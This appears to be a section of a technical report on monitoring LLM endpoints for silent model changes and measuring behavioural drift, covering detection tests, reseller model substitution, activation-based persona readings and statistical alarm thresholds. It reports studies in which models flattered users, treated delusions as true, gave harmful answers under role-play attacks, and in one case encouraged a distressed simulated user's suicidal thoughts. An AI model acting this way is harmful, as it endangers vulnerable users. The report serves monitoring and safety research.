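B3IT, short for Black-Box Border Input Tracking, needs only text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for border inputs, prompts on which two next tokens have almost the same score. From the temperature formula, the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{(z_1 - z_2)/T}$$

When two tokens are tied, each comes up half the time. If an update raises the first token's score by 0.02, its share rises only to 50.5% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.01, the first token becomes $e^2$, or 7.4, times as likely as the second, and its share rises to 88%. Lowering the temperature therefore magnifies the effect of a tiny change in the scores of tied tokens. On an ordinary prompt, where the first token leads by a full point, the same update has no visible effect at a temperature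 of 0.01, because that token is chosen practically every time before and after.

The method finds border inputs by trying many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that give more than one answer. It then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check samples each prompt three times and computes the total variation distance from the reference, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's old and new shares.

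If a tie has broken, all three new answers are the same and the distance is 0.5. If a 50–50 tie still holds, the answers split two to one with probability 3/4, which gives a distance of 1/6. They all match by luck with probability 1/4, which gives a distance of 1/2. The average distance is then 0.25. One prompt is therefore unreliable, but the chance that all five prompts each give three matching answers by luck is $(1/4)^5$, or about 0.1%.

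Exact ties are common in practice, probably because of rounding and variation between requests, although in theory they should almost never happen. The search found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. It required paying for extra reasoning tokens on some endpoints, and it failed on two that hide the model's reasoning.

### Fingerprints of whole endpoints

Border inputs differ between models, so after a change the operator may have to search for new ones. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use the same prompts for every endpoint. Their system, Stability Monitor, makes 800 short requests and converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near each other. The set of embeddings is the endpoint's fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints, the system computes the energy distance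 for each prompt:

$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X - Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X - X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y - Y'\|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are embeddings of answers from the first fingerprint, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are embeddings of answers from the second. The formula is twice the average distance between embeddings from different fingerprints, minus the average distance within each fingerprint. The system adds the results over all prompts and computes a p-value with a permutation test. It then combines the p-values of successive fingerprints using e-values, a way of accumulating evidence over repeated tests.

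Leshin and colleagues tested the system on a local endpoint, taking a fingerprint every hour. It flagged a new model family, a new version, a different serving program and an 8-bit version at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to flag a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They report no false alarm rate, so these trials show only that the system can react to such changes.

After each detection, the system adopts the latest fingerprint as its new baseline. An operator should also keep the original one to see how much the endpoint has changed in total.

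### Accuracy and cost on TinyChange

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built TinyChange to measure how small a change a test can detect. They made 58 altered copies of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, 290 copies in all. For some copies, they continued training on 1 to 512 real conversations, updating either all the weights or, with LoRA, only a small set of added weights. In others, they deleted from about 0.1% to 100% of the weights or added random noise. They then used each test to compare each original model with itself 1,000 times and with each of its copies 1,000 times.

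They report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true alarm rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a higher statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table also includes a later version of TinyChange, tested on nine models, and a simple alternative to it, a quiz of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The yearly costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

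| Method | Access needed | Models tested | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 5 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | Text | 5 | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 5 | 0.670 | $146 |
| B3IT | Text, lowest temperature | 9 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature 0 | Text, lowest temperature | 9 | 0.88 | $67 |

The difference in cost is far more certain than the difference in accuracy. The 95% intervals for log-probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the quiz (0.802 to 0.944) overlap widely. Model Equality Testing also does much better at temperature 0 than its first result suggests.

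Going by the token counts in the paper, the $0.14 pays for only one request an hour, so ten new samples take ten hours to collect. A full test every hour would cost about $1.40, close to B3IT's $2.20, which seems to cover a full test. An operator can afford any of these amounts.

An average AUC also depends on which changes the benchmark contains. Log-probability tracking could reliably detect the deletion of 0.1% of the weights, while Model Equality Testing could do so only when about half were deleted. LoRA training was hard for every method to detect because it changed the weights much less than full training did. TinyChange doesn't include quantization or changes to the system prompt or hardware, so its scores may not apply to them.

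### Suspected changes at commercial endpoints

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24. A 5% significance level would have produced many false alarms across so many comparisons, so they used a much stricter rule. The statistic had to exceed its recent average by 12 standard deviations and be above 1.0, which means that a typical token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule misses most of the subtle changes the method detected on TinyChange.

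They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven of the providers. The endpoints were observed for a combined 42.8 years, so the rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Rates ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, but this doesn't show that such models are less stable, because they may have made up most of the sample.

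The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. None confirmed a particular change, so the 37 changes are still only suspected, though shifts this large are unlikely to be due to chance. At least one of the changes looks trivial. On an endpoint at the provider Chutes, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

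Smaller studies have had some of their detections confirmed. B3IT found eight changes among 53 endpoints over 23 days, and provider Together AI's public changelog accounts for one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. It had announced the change, but software still using the old name would have received the new model anyway. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint at Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

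In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the published weights. Eleven failed the test, even though it accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any optimization that alters the output. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and the paper declares this interest.

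### Resellers

An operator who buys access through a reseller must trust the reseller as well as the model's provider. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. They tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, a tool that sends selected questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. For example, the endpoints sold as GPT-5 by two services most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

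In trials with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. The eleven failures are therefore too many to be mostly false alarms, but individual results are less certain. Four of the eleven matched a more expensive model than the one advertised, which a reseller would have little reason to supply. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a model's identity but does not prove it.

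A newer test, described in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), is much cheaper. It prompts a model to pick from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and these patterns differ even within a model family. With five questions asked 50 times each, an audit of the four models priced in the paper cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for those four models.

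Those results apply only when the settings stay the same. When Miao and colleagues kept the same model but added an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase, the test flagged DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of audits. A buyer who treated every alarm as proof of fraud would therefore accuse some honest resellers.

Resellers can also mix models. If a share $s$ of answers comes from a substitute, the MMD falls to $s^2$ times its value for a full substitution, so a 20% share gives only 4% of that value. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead looks for individual answers that are improbable under the claimed model, arguing that honest changes to settings shift the whole batch. A reseller who recognises the test prompts can still send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one.

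### Using the result

A detected change is not necessarily a deterioration. When Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their programming accuracy, the MMD explained only 39% of the variation. The alarm also doesn't identify which behaviour changed. An operator can't tell from a different first token after the letter "x" how the chatbot now answers questions about medicines.

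The cause also can't be determined from the alarm alone. The Together AI and Parasail alarms came from a new model and new hardware respectively, but nothing in the alarms distinguishes the two. Some endpoints also vary so much that it is unclear what would count as a change. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of the Kimi K2 model at the provider DeepInfra set off an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, set off none.

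Passing a test is also only weak evidence that the model hasn't changed. All three resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied passed the LLMmap identity check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through the resellers and 84% through Google. A provider could also shorten answers without changing the first token, and a test that checks only that token would miss the change.

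Faults that affect few requests are especially easy to miss. When Anthropic's routing fault still affected 0.8% of requests, a set of 24 test requests had an 18% chance of including at least one that went to the wrong server.

Even so, any operator who depends on another company's endpoint should run one of these tests, because a year of monitoring costs less than paying someone to read one alert. Log-probability tracking is the better choice where the API supports it, and B3IT is the substitute where it doesn't. When a test raises an alert, the operator runs the probes for the behaviours that matter and compares the answers with the baseline. Researchers who report results for a named model also need these tests, as do regulators, whose earlier assessments may no longer apply if the model has changed.

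Providers can benefit most from these tests because they can always read their own log-probabilities and can test each group of servers separately, which would make a fault like Anthropic's much easier to find. A team that runs its own copy of an open model can check the weights file directly, but should still run a test whenever it changes the hardware or the serving software.

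## Measuring drift in real conversations

An endpoint test can show that a model has changed, but the operator also has to examine real conversations to find out whether users now get different answers. These conversations reflect changes in the users as well as in the chatbot.

### Telling input shift from behavioural drift

The simplest measure is the rate of a labelled behaviour, such as refusal, in a random sample of replies, corrected for the judge's errors. It covers only behaviours someone has defined, and it doesn't separate changes in what users send from changes in how the chatbot responds.

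Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that refuses 2% of general requests and 10% of medical ones. Over the summer, medical requests become more common, and in August the chatbot also starts refusing a larger share of them.

| | General requests | Refused | Medical requests | Refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 75% | 2% | 25% | 10% | 4.0% |
| July | 60% | 2% | 40% | 10% | 5.2% |
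| August | 60% | 2% | 40% | 12% | 6.0% |

The rise from June to July is all input shift. To split the two-point rise from June to August, let $w_i$ be the share of topic $i$ in June and $r_i$ its refusal rate, and let $w'_i$ and $r'_i$ be the August figures. Then

$$R' - R = \sum_i (w'_i - w_i)\,r_i + \sum_i w_i\,(r'_i - r_i) + \sum_i (w'_i - w_i)(r'_i - r_i)$$

The first sum is the effect of the new mix at the old refusal rates, 0.15 × 10% − 0.15 × 2% = 1.2 points. The second is the effect of the new behaviour at the old mix, 0.25 × 2 points = 0.5 points. The third, 0.15 × 2 points = 0.3 points, arises because the additional medical questions are also refused at the higher rate. Both changes produce it together, so the operator should decide beforehand which one to count it under. Measuring behaviour at the August mix would include it, giving 0.8 points instead of 0.5.

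The old mix is better for a drift alarm because it stays fixed. The operator weights each month's refusal rates by June's shares, which gives an overall rate of 4.0% in June and July and 4.5% in August. Distinguishing 4.0% from 4.5% takes about 25,500 conversations a month, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Distinguishing 10% from 12% among medical requests alone takes only about 3,800, so it is better to sample each topic separately.

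The method can fail when the questions within a topic change. If June's medical questions were mostly about flu jabs and August's are mostly about mixing painkillers with alcohol, the medical refusal rate can rise even if the chatbot handles each question as it did before. Narrower topics help, but each then has fewer conversations. A better check is to have the current chatbot answer June's stored medical questions again. If it still refuses 10% of them, the rise is probably due to the different questions in August.

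### Embedding distances

Embeddings, which Stability Monitor uses for its fingerprints, let an operator compare replies without first defining a behaviour. *SPASM* (2026), a framework for simulating people in long dialogues, puts the same questions to a simulated person at intervals and measures how far each answer has moved from the first one:

$$\text{Drift}_t = 1 - \cos(\text{emb}(r_t), \text{emb}(r_0))$$

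Here $r_0$ is the first answer and $r_t$ is the answer at turn $t$. The distance is 0 when the two embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

An operator can use the same measure across months by comparing the average embedding of August's replies on a topic with June's. Two random halves of June's replies will also differ a little, and the difference between months has to be larger than this noise to suggest drift. It also helps to embed the users' messages separately, because if they have moved as far as the replies, input shift is the more likely explanation.

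An embedding distance doesn't show what changed in the replies. "You can take these two together" and "You can't take these two together" have opposite meanings but share almost all their words, so they may get similar embeddings. A new habit of opening with a greeting also shifts every reply's embedding a little. A large distance is therefore a reason to read a sample of replies, but a small distance is only weak evidence that the content hasn't changed.

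### Clio and clusters of conversations

Clusters of summaries are easier to interpret. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to see how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. For each conversation, a model answers a question such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software embeds these answers and clusters them with k-means, which places each answer in the cluster whose centre is nearest. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster, and further rounds of clustering arrange thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings. Clio drops clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information.

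Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics to the right broad category, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Real conversations often change topic more than synthetic ones do, so accuracy is probably lower in live use. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters.

Clio mostly measures what people ask, so it is good for finding input shift. It can supply the topics for the calculation above, and analysts can colour its map by each cluster's growth or share of refusals. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam, a pattern that no single conversation revealed. Anthropic also used it to find topics on which its safety classifiers fired too often or too rarely.

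The operator can see a change in the chatbot's replies only if one of the questions asked about each conversation concerns the replies. The minimum cluster size protects privacy, but it also hides rare events, including one person's crisis. If the operator reclusters the conversations each month, the clusters change, so a topic may seem to grow only because its boundary moved. To compare August with June, the operator should keep June's clusters and assign August's conversations to them.

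### Early and late turns

One way to measure drift within conversations is to label every reply and compare early turns with late ones. The comparison should include only conversations that reach the late turn, because these may differ from shorter ones from the start. Suppose the chatbot gives unsafe advice in 1% of all replies at turn 3 and 4% at turn 60. If the conversations that reach turn 60 are mostly role-play and long personal talks, their rate may already have been 4% at turn 3. Even within these conversations, users may be asking for riskier things by turn 60, so a rise could reflect changes in their requests as well as in the chatbot's behavior.

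Scripted or simulated users reduce the problem. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. An open model, Kimi K2, played a user with manic, delusional or conspiratorial ideas, starting from 14 prepared openings. Research assistants graded each reply for eight behaviours, such as flattering the user, treating a delusion as true, pushing back or suggesting outside help.

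In ChatGPT's chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall. But ChatGPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. An average over the conversation would not show this difference, which matters a great deal to a user who is getting worse. The turn-by-turn grades are fairly noisy, since the two human graders' scores correlated at only 0.41.

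### One ChatGPT model, two months apart

Kirgis and colleagues also found that such results can go out of date quickly. They compared their API tests from early October 2025 with mid-August results from SpiralBench, a benchmark by their co-author Sam Paech. Both sets used the same 14 openings and GPT-5 as the grader. In August, the endpoint named gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October, the difference was about the same size in the opposite direction.

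With only 14 openings, a small difference could easily be due to chance, but a reversal this large probably isn't. A difference in how the two groups ran the test is also a less likely explanation than it might seem, because the ChatGPT-4o endpoint gave about the same results both times. Most plausibly, OpenAI changed the model or its settings but kept the name. The word "latest" in the name suggests that it was never meant to refer to one fixed version.

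The comparison covers only the API, and the chat interface can behave quite differently. In October, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. People using the ChatGPT app may therefore not have seen the same change, but the reversal still shows that an operator can't rely on a two-month-old test of long conversations, even if the model's name is the same.

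### Persona vectors

All the measures so far use text. Someone who runs the model can also read its activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model processes a conversation. Activations vary with the conversation's content, even though the model's weights stay the same from one message to the next.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space that corresponds to a trait. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) computed these vectors for six traits, including sycophancy, toxicity and empathy, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. For sycophancy, they wrote five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt to elicit flattery and one to elicit the opposite. The model answered 40 questions under each prompt, for a total of 400 answers, and a judge model discarded those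 that did not show the intended trait. Karny and colleagues averaged the activations over each remaining answer, then averaged the results separately for the sycophantic and opposite groups. The vector $v$ is the sycophantic average minus the opposite one.

To score a live conversation, they take the activation $a$ at the last token of the user's message, just before the model begins its reply, and compute how far it extends along the vector:

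$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

This example uses two components, though real activations have thousands. Let $v$ be (3, 4), so that $\|v\|^2$ is 25. If the activation at turn 2 is (2, 1), the score is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/25 = 0.4. If the activation at turn 20 is (5, 5), the score is 35/25 = 1.4. The score has risen by 1, which means the model's state has moved towards sycophancy by the full length of $v$.

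The choice of token and layer affects the reading. *Persona Matters* (2026), which builds its vectors in much the same way, computes three versions of them: the average over the prompt, the average over the reply, and the value at the last token of the prompt. An operator has to use the same tokens and layer for every reading.

To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had another model write system prompts that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores followed the requested levels closely, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation accounted for) of at least 0.90 for every trait. This is good evidence that the scores respond to instructions, but weaker evidence about drift. A model that becomes slightly more sycophantic over sixty turns does so without being instructed to, and the test compared the scores with the requested levels, not with the replies.

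### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector requires someone to choose the trait it measures. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, whatever it has moved towards. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers discarded the answers that did not play the role, then averaged the activations over the remaining answers for each role. The axis is the model's average activation as an ordinary assistant minus the average over all the fully played roles.

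They then had other models play users in four areas, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each. Coding and writing help barely moved the models along the axis. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the AI's own nature moved all three models well away from the assistant end. The messages that did this either disclosed emotional distress or asked the model to reflect on itself, describe what its experience felt like or write in a particular voice. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted far and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

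The drift may depend less on the length of the conversation than the word "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A low reading at turn 14 may therefore mainly reflect something painful the user has just written. In this report's terms, the axis partly measures input shift within the conversation.

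The link with harm is moderate. Lu and colleagues asked the models to play a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. The models' position on the axis in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Far from that end, the rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

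### ContextEcho

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured drift in the text of the answers. To keep the user's latest message from affecting the result, they copy a conversation at some point, ask the copy a fixed, unrelated question and then delete the copy. The original conversation continues without that question, which matters because in one of their experiments even a short inserted exchange about unit conversions partly restored the model's usual manner.

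For comparison, the same model answers the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge scores both answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant), and the drift is the filler score minus the conversation score. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after a real session, a drift of 0.83. The main questions are about the model as a programmer, such as which programming language it likes best. Models tend to reply that they have no preferences, but after drifting they pick Python.

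The 57 sessions came from 29 volunteers who used two programming assistants, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Ding and colleagues first tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns, with 22 of the models tested at 12 points in the session. They then tested a smaller group of models on all 57 sessions.

On the single session, 17 of the 23 models drifted by at least 0.30. Neither a model's maker nor its use of reasoning predicted whether it would. Drift usually began early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by the first step and Sonnet 4.6 by step 25, but Opus 4.1 had not drifted by step 1,500. On factual questions such as 7 times 8, 21 of the 22 models tested did not drift. These assistants automatically summarize the conversation to save space, and across all 57 sessions this made almost no difference to drift.

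The size of the drift depends heavily on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average over the 57 sessions was +0.17 with the main judge, but as low as −0.12 with the other four. The judges agreed better on which models drifted more. An operator can therefore use this method to compare two models or two months scored by the same judge, but a single value means little on its own.

Shuffled text from the same session, or text from an unrelated one, caused about as much drift as the real history did, so the cause is less specific than "a long session" suggests. Most of the 23 models were also continuing a transcript that Claude had written, so the test shows how they react to another model's style. Whether they would drift as much in their own sessions is unknown.

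### From coding sessions to chatbots

The procedure of copying, probing and comparing with filler should work for any chatbot whose operator stores conversations and can resend them, but the numbers measured here do not carry over to other deployments. Eight of the 57 sessions were research or writing work, and Sonnet 4.5 drifted by 0.37 and 0.62 in two non-programming sessions, so drift is not limited to code. But none of the sessions resembled a lonely person's nightly conversations with a chatbot, and Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations made models drift much further than coding did.

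A programming assistant that names a favourite language has drifted, but hardly anyone would call it dangerous. Ding and colleagues did find practical problems. After a real session, several models ignored an instruction to reply with only a single command, or wrote several times as much as they did after filler. These results don't show how often a chatbot would give unsafe medical advice at turn 60. To measure that, an operator would copy stored long conversations and ask a question in each copy about, say, stopping a prescribed drug, keeping the reasoning setting fixed because reasoning can hide drift.

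Drift needs to be measured again for each new model. In tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, more than any earlier model, while GPT-6 drifted by only 0.01 points.

### Nautilus Compass

An operator who cannot copy conversations might consider a lighter tool. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes software for programming assistants that compares each user message with short example sentences, called anchors. Twenty-five anchors describe good practice, such as checking a website after an update, and 35 describe known mistakes, such as putting a password in the code. The score is the average cosine similarity to the three nearest good anchors, minus the same average for the three nearest bad ones. If the similarities are 0.48, 0.45 and 0.42 for the good anchors and 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 for the bad ones, the score is 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05.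 This is below the threshold of −0.032, so the tool adds a warning to the model's instructions and lists the anchors that matched.

The tool needs no access to weights and runs on an ordinary computer. Wang calls it a detector of persona drift, but it measures whether the user's message resembles messages linked to past trouble. It does not use the chatbot's replies, so the score would not change if the chatbot began answering the same messages differently.

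The accuracy is also uncertain. On 100 messages written for the test, the AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.92 as Wang improved the anchors, but the last step, from 0.84 to 0.92, used anchors based on messages the tool had misclassified in that same test. The abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on real messages, but in the section on that test Wang writes that the figures will follow later. The most useful result is that rewriting general maxims as first-person descriptions of tasks raised the AUC from 0.51 to 0.79, which shows how strongly embeddings respond to the form of a sentence. Embedding distances between replies have the same weakness.

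Wang also tested whether the warnings help. Six models answered 20 risky messages with and without a warning. The average safety score rose from 0.830 without it to 0.840 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Resistance to inventing past agreements rose from 0.80 to 0.87, but this was one of four behaviours tested, and with four tests, a result this strong (p about 0.03) would not be very surprising by chance.

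### Internal and behavioural readings compared

Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis require access to the model's activations. The provider of a closed model has this access, as does anyone who runs an open model, but a company that pays to use a closed model through an API does not.

Where activations are available, reading them takes little extra computing and gives a measurement for every turn before the reply is sent, in time to hold it back. The measurement also varies continuously, so it can change before any reply falls into a bad category. Karny and colleagues add that a model may favour the user's opinion over the facts without the text showing it. But an operator who sees a reading that suggests this alongside a normal reply can't easily tell a hidden problem from a false alarm.

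A shift along an internal direction shows that the model's state has become more like its state when it played certain roles or followed certain instructions, but not that its replies have changed. Ding and colleagues tested the connection between internal state and replies on Qwen 3 32B, one of the models for which Lu and colleagues had published an axis. After a long session had moved the model away from the assistant end of the axis, they pushed its activations back by adding a multiple of the axis at one layer. The internal reading recovered steadily as they pushed harder, but the judge's score for the answers fell slightly, by 0.24 points.

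This experiment tested four strengths of push at one layer of one model, and nobody checked whether the push made the text less fluent. Lu and colleagues got a better result by stopping the activations of Qwen and Llama from falling below a set point on the axis at several layers at once. Harmful answers to role-play attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. So the axis influences some behaviour, but an operator can't assume that it controls the behaviour in question. If an internal reading sets off an alert, someone still has to look at the replies before closing it, even if the reading has returned to normal.

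A steady reading doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe, because each vector measures only one direction and the chatbot can get worse in others. The vectors are also specific to one set of weights, so the operator has to recompute and revalidate them after an update. Even then, a score of 1.4 on the new model may not mean the same as 1.4 on the old one. Replies to the same probes are easier to interpret when comparing versions.

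## Setting the threshold for a drift alarm

Any measure of drift varies from day to day even when the chatbot hasn't changed, so the operator needs a rule for how large a difference should raise an alert. A lower threshold catches real changes sooner but causes more false alarms.

### Why a 5% test fails as a daily alarm

If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. That may be acceptable for a single comparison of June with July. But an operator who repeats the test every day on new conversations can expect about 18 false alarms a year, and has a 51% chance of at least one in the first two weeks. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour, so a 5% level would have given them about 227 false alarms a day.

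Pooling the conversations still leads to false alarms. If the operator adds each day's sample to the earlier ones and recalculates the p-value, it will fluctuate and eventually fall below 5%, even if the chatbot never changes.

A continuous alarm should be judged by two averages. The first is the time between false alarms when nothing has changed, which statisticians call the in-control average run length. The second is the detection delay, the time from a real change to the alarm. Much research uses a run length of 200 or 370 readings, but Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, advise choosing it by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of missed changes.

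### The Shewhart chart

Walter Shewhart developed the control chart for factories and described it in a book in 1931. Let $x_t$ be the reading on day $t$, $\mu_0$ the baseline average and $\sigma_0$ the standard error of a daily reading. The usual rule is

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}, \qquad \text{alarm if } |z_t| > 3$$

Suppose the operator samples 2,000 independent conversations a day and the baseline refusal rate is 4%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96 / 2000}$, or 0.44 percentage points. The chart raises an alarm when the daily rate is below about 2.7% or above about 5.3%, which means at most 53 refusals or at least 107. If the readings are normally distributed, chance alone triggers an alarm on 0.27% of days, about once every 370 days.

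If the rate rises by one standard error, to 4.44%, and stays there, the upper limit is still two standard errors above the new average. The chance of an alarm is then 2.3% a day, and the average delay is about 44 days. One time in ten, the delay is over 100 days. The example chatbot, which gets 1.4 million requests a day, would refuse about 270,000 more requests than usual in 44 days.

Some operators add rules that trigger an alarm on patterns, such as several readings in a row on the same side of the average. SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL* reports a simulation in which using all eight common rules cut the delay in detecting this rise to about 9.7 readings, but increased false alarms from one every 370 readings to one every 88.5.

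### The CUSUM

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, gets a similar delay with far fewer false alarms by adding up small differences over time. It has one running total for rises and one for falls:

$$C^+_t = \max(0,\; C^+_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

$$C^-_t = \max(0,\; C^-_{t-1} - z_t - k)$$

Both totals start at zero, and the alarm goes off when either exceeds a threshold $h$. Subtracting $k$ every day brings the totals back towards zero while the rate is normal. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, recommends setting $k$ to half the shift the operator wants to detect. The chart then detects that shift with the shortest delay of any chart with the same time between false alarms. The common choice of $k$ = 0.5 and $h$ = 5 is meant to detect a shift of one standard error.

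Here are eight days after a lasting rise. The expected count at the baseline is 80 refusals, and one standard error is 8.76.

| Day | Refusals in 2,000 | $z_t$ | $C^+_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 94 | 1.60 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 83 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 97 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 88 | 0.91 | 2.98 |
| 6 | 95 | 1.71 | 4.19 |
| 7 | 91 | 1.26 | 4.94 |
| 8 | 93 | 1.48 | 5.93 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm on day 8, although no count comes near the Shewhart limit of 107. The total was last at zero just before day 1, so the operator can start with the change log for day 1. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, shows how to estimate the new level. The average rise here is 5.93/8 + 0.5 = 1.24 standard errors, which puts the new rate at about 4.5%. Such estimates tend to be too high, because alarms usually follow a run of high readings.

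The chapter compares the two charts for shifts of several sizes. The table lists the chapter's average run lengths in days, next to the corresponding refusal rates in this example.

| Lasting rise, in standard errors | New refusal rate | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 4.0% | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 4.2% | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 4.4% | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5.3% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

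The CUSUM detects small changes much faster than the Shewhart chart, but large ones slightly more slowly. The Shewhart chart is also better at catching a fault that lasts only one day. The chapter and Zwetsloot et al. therefore both support running the two together, though false alarms would then come roughly every 200 days.

Lowering $h$ from 5 to 4 would shorten the CUSUM's delay for a one-standard-error rise from about 10 days to 8, but false alarms would come about every 170 days. A larger sample is a better way to cut the delay. Sampling 8,000 conversations a day halves the standard error, so the same rise equals two standard errors and the delay falls to four days with no additional false alarms. Very large samples, however, can make the alarm too sensitive. A three-sigma chart of all 1.4 million daily requests would flag a rate of 4.05%, which hardly anyone would want to investigate.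 Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend widening the limits or raising $k$ so that the alarm responds only to changes that matter in practice.

Monitoring a real chatbot will usually produce more false alarms than the table shows. If news events and repeat users make the daily rate vary by 0.6 points instead of 0.44, a three-sigma chart with the theoretical limits gives a false alarm every 35 days. The operator can prevent this by setting the limits from the variation observed between baseline days. Underestimating the baseline average also increases false alarms. With 30 days of data, the average has a standard error of 0.08 points. If it is too low by that amount, the CUSUM gives a false alarm roughly every 215 days instead of every 465.

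### E-values and e-processes

An e-value expresses evidence as the winnings from a bet. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets on each conversation that the chatbot will refuse, at odds that are fair if the refusal rate is 4%. She expects a rate of 4.4%, so she places her bets to make her money change as follows:

$$W_n = W_{n-1} \times \begin{cases} 0.044/0.040 = 1.1 & \text{if the chatbot refuses} \\ 0.956/0.960 \approx 0.996 & \text{if it answers} \end{cases}$$

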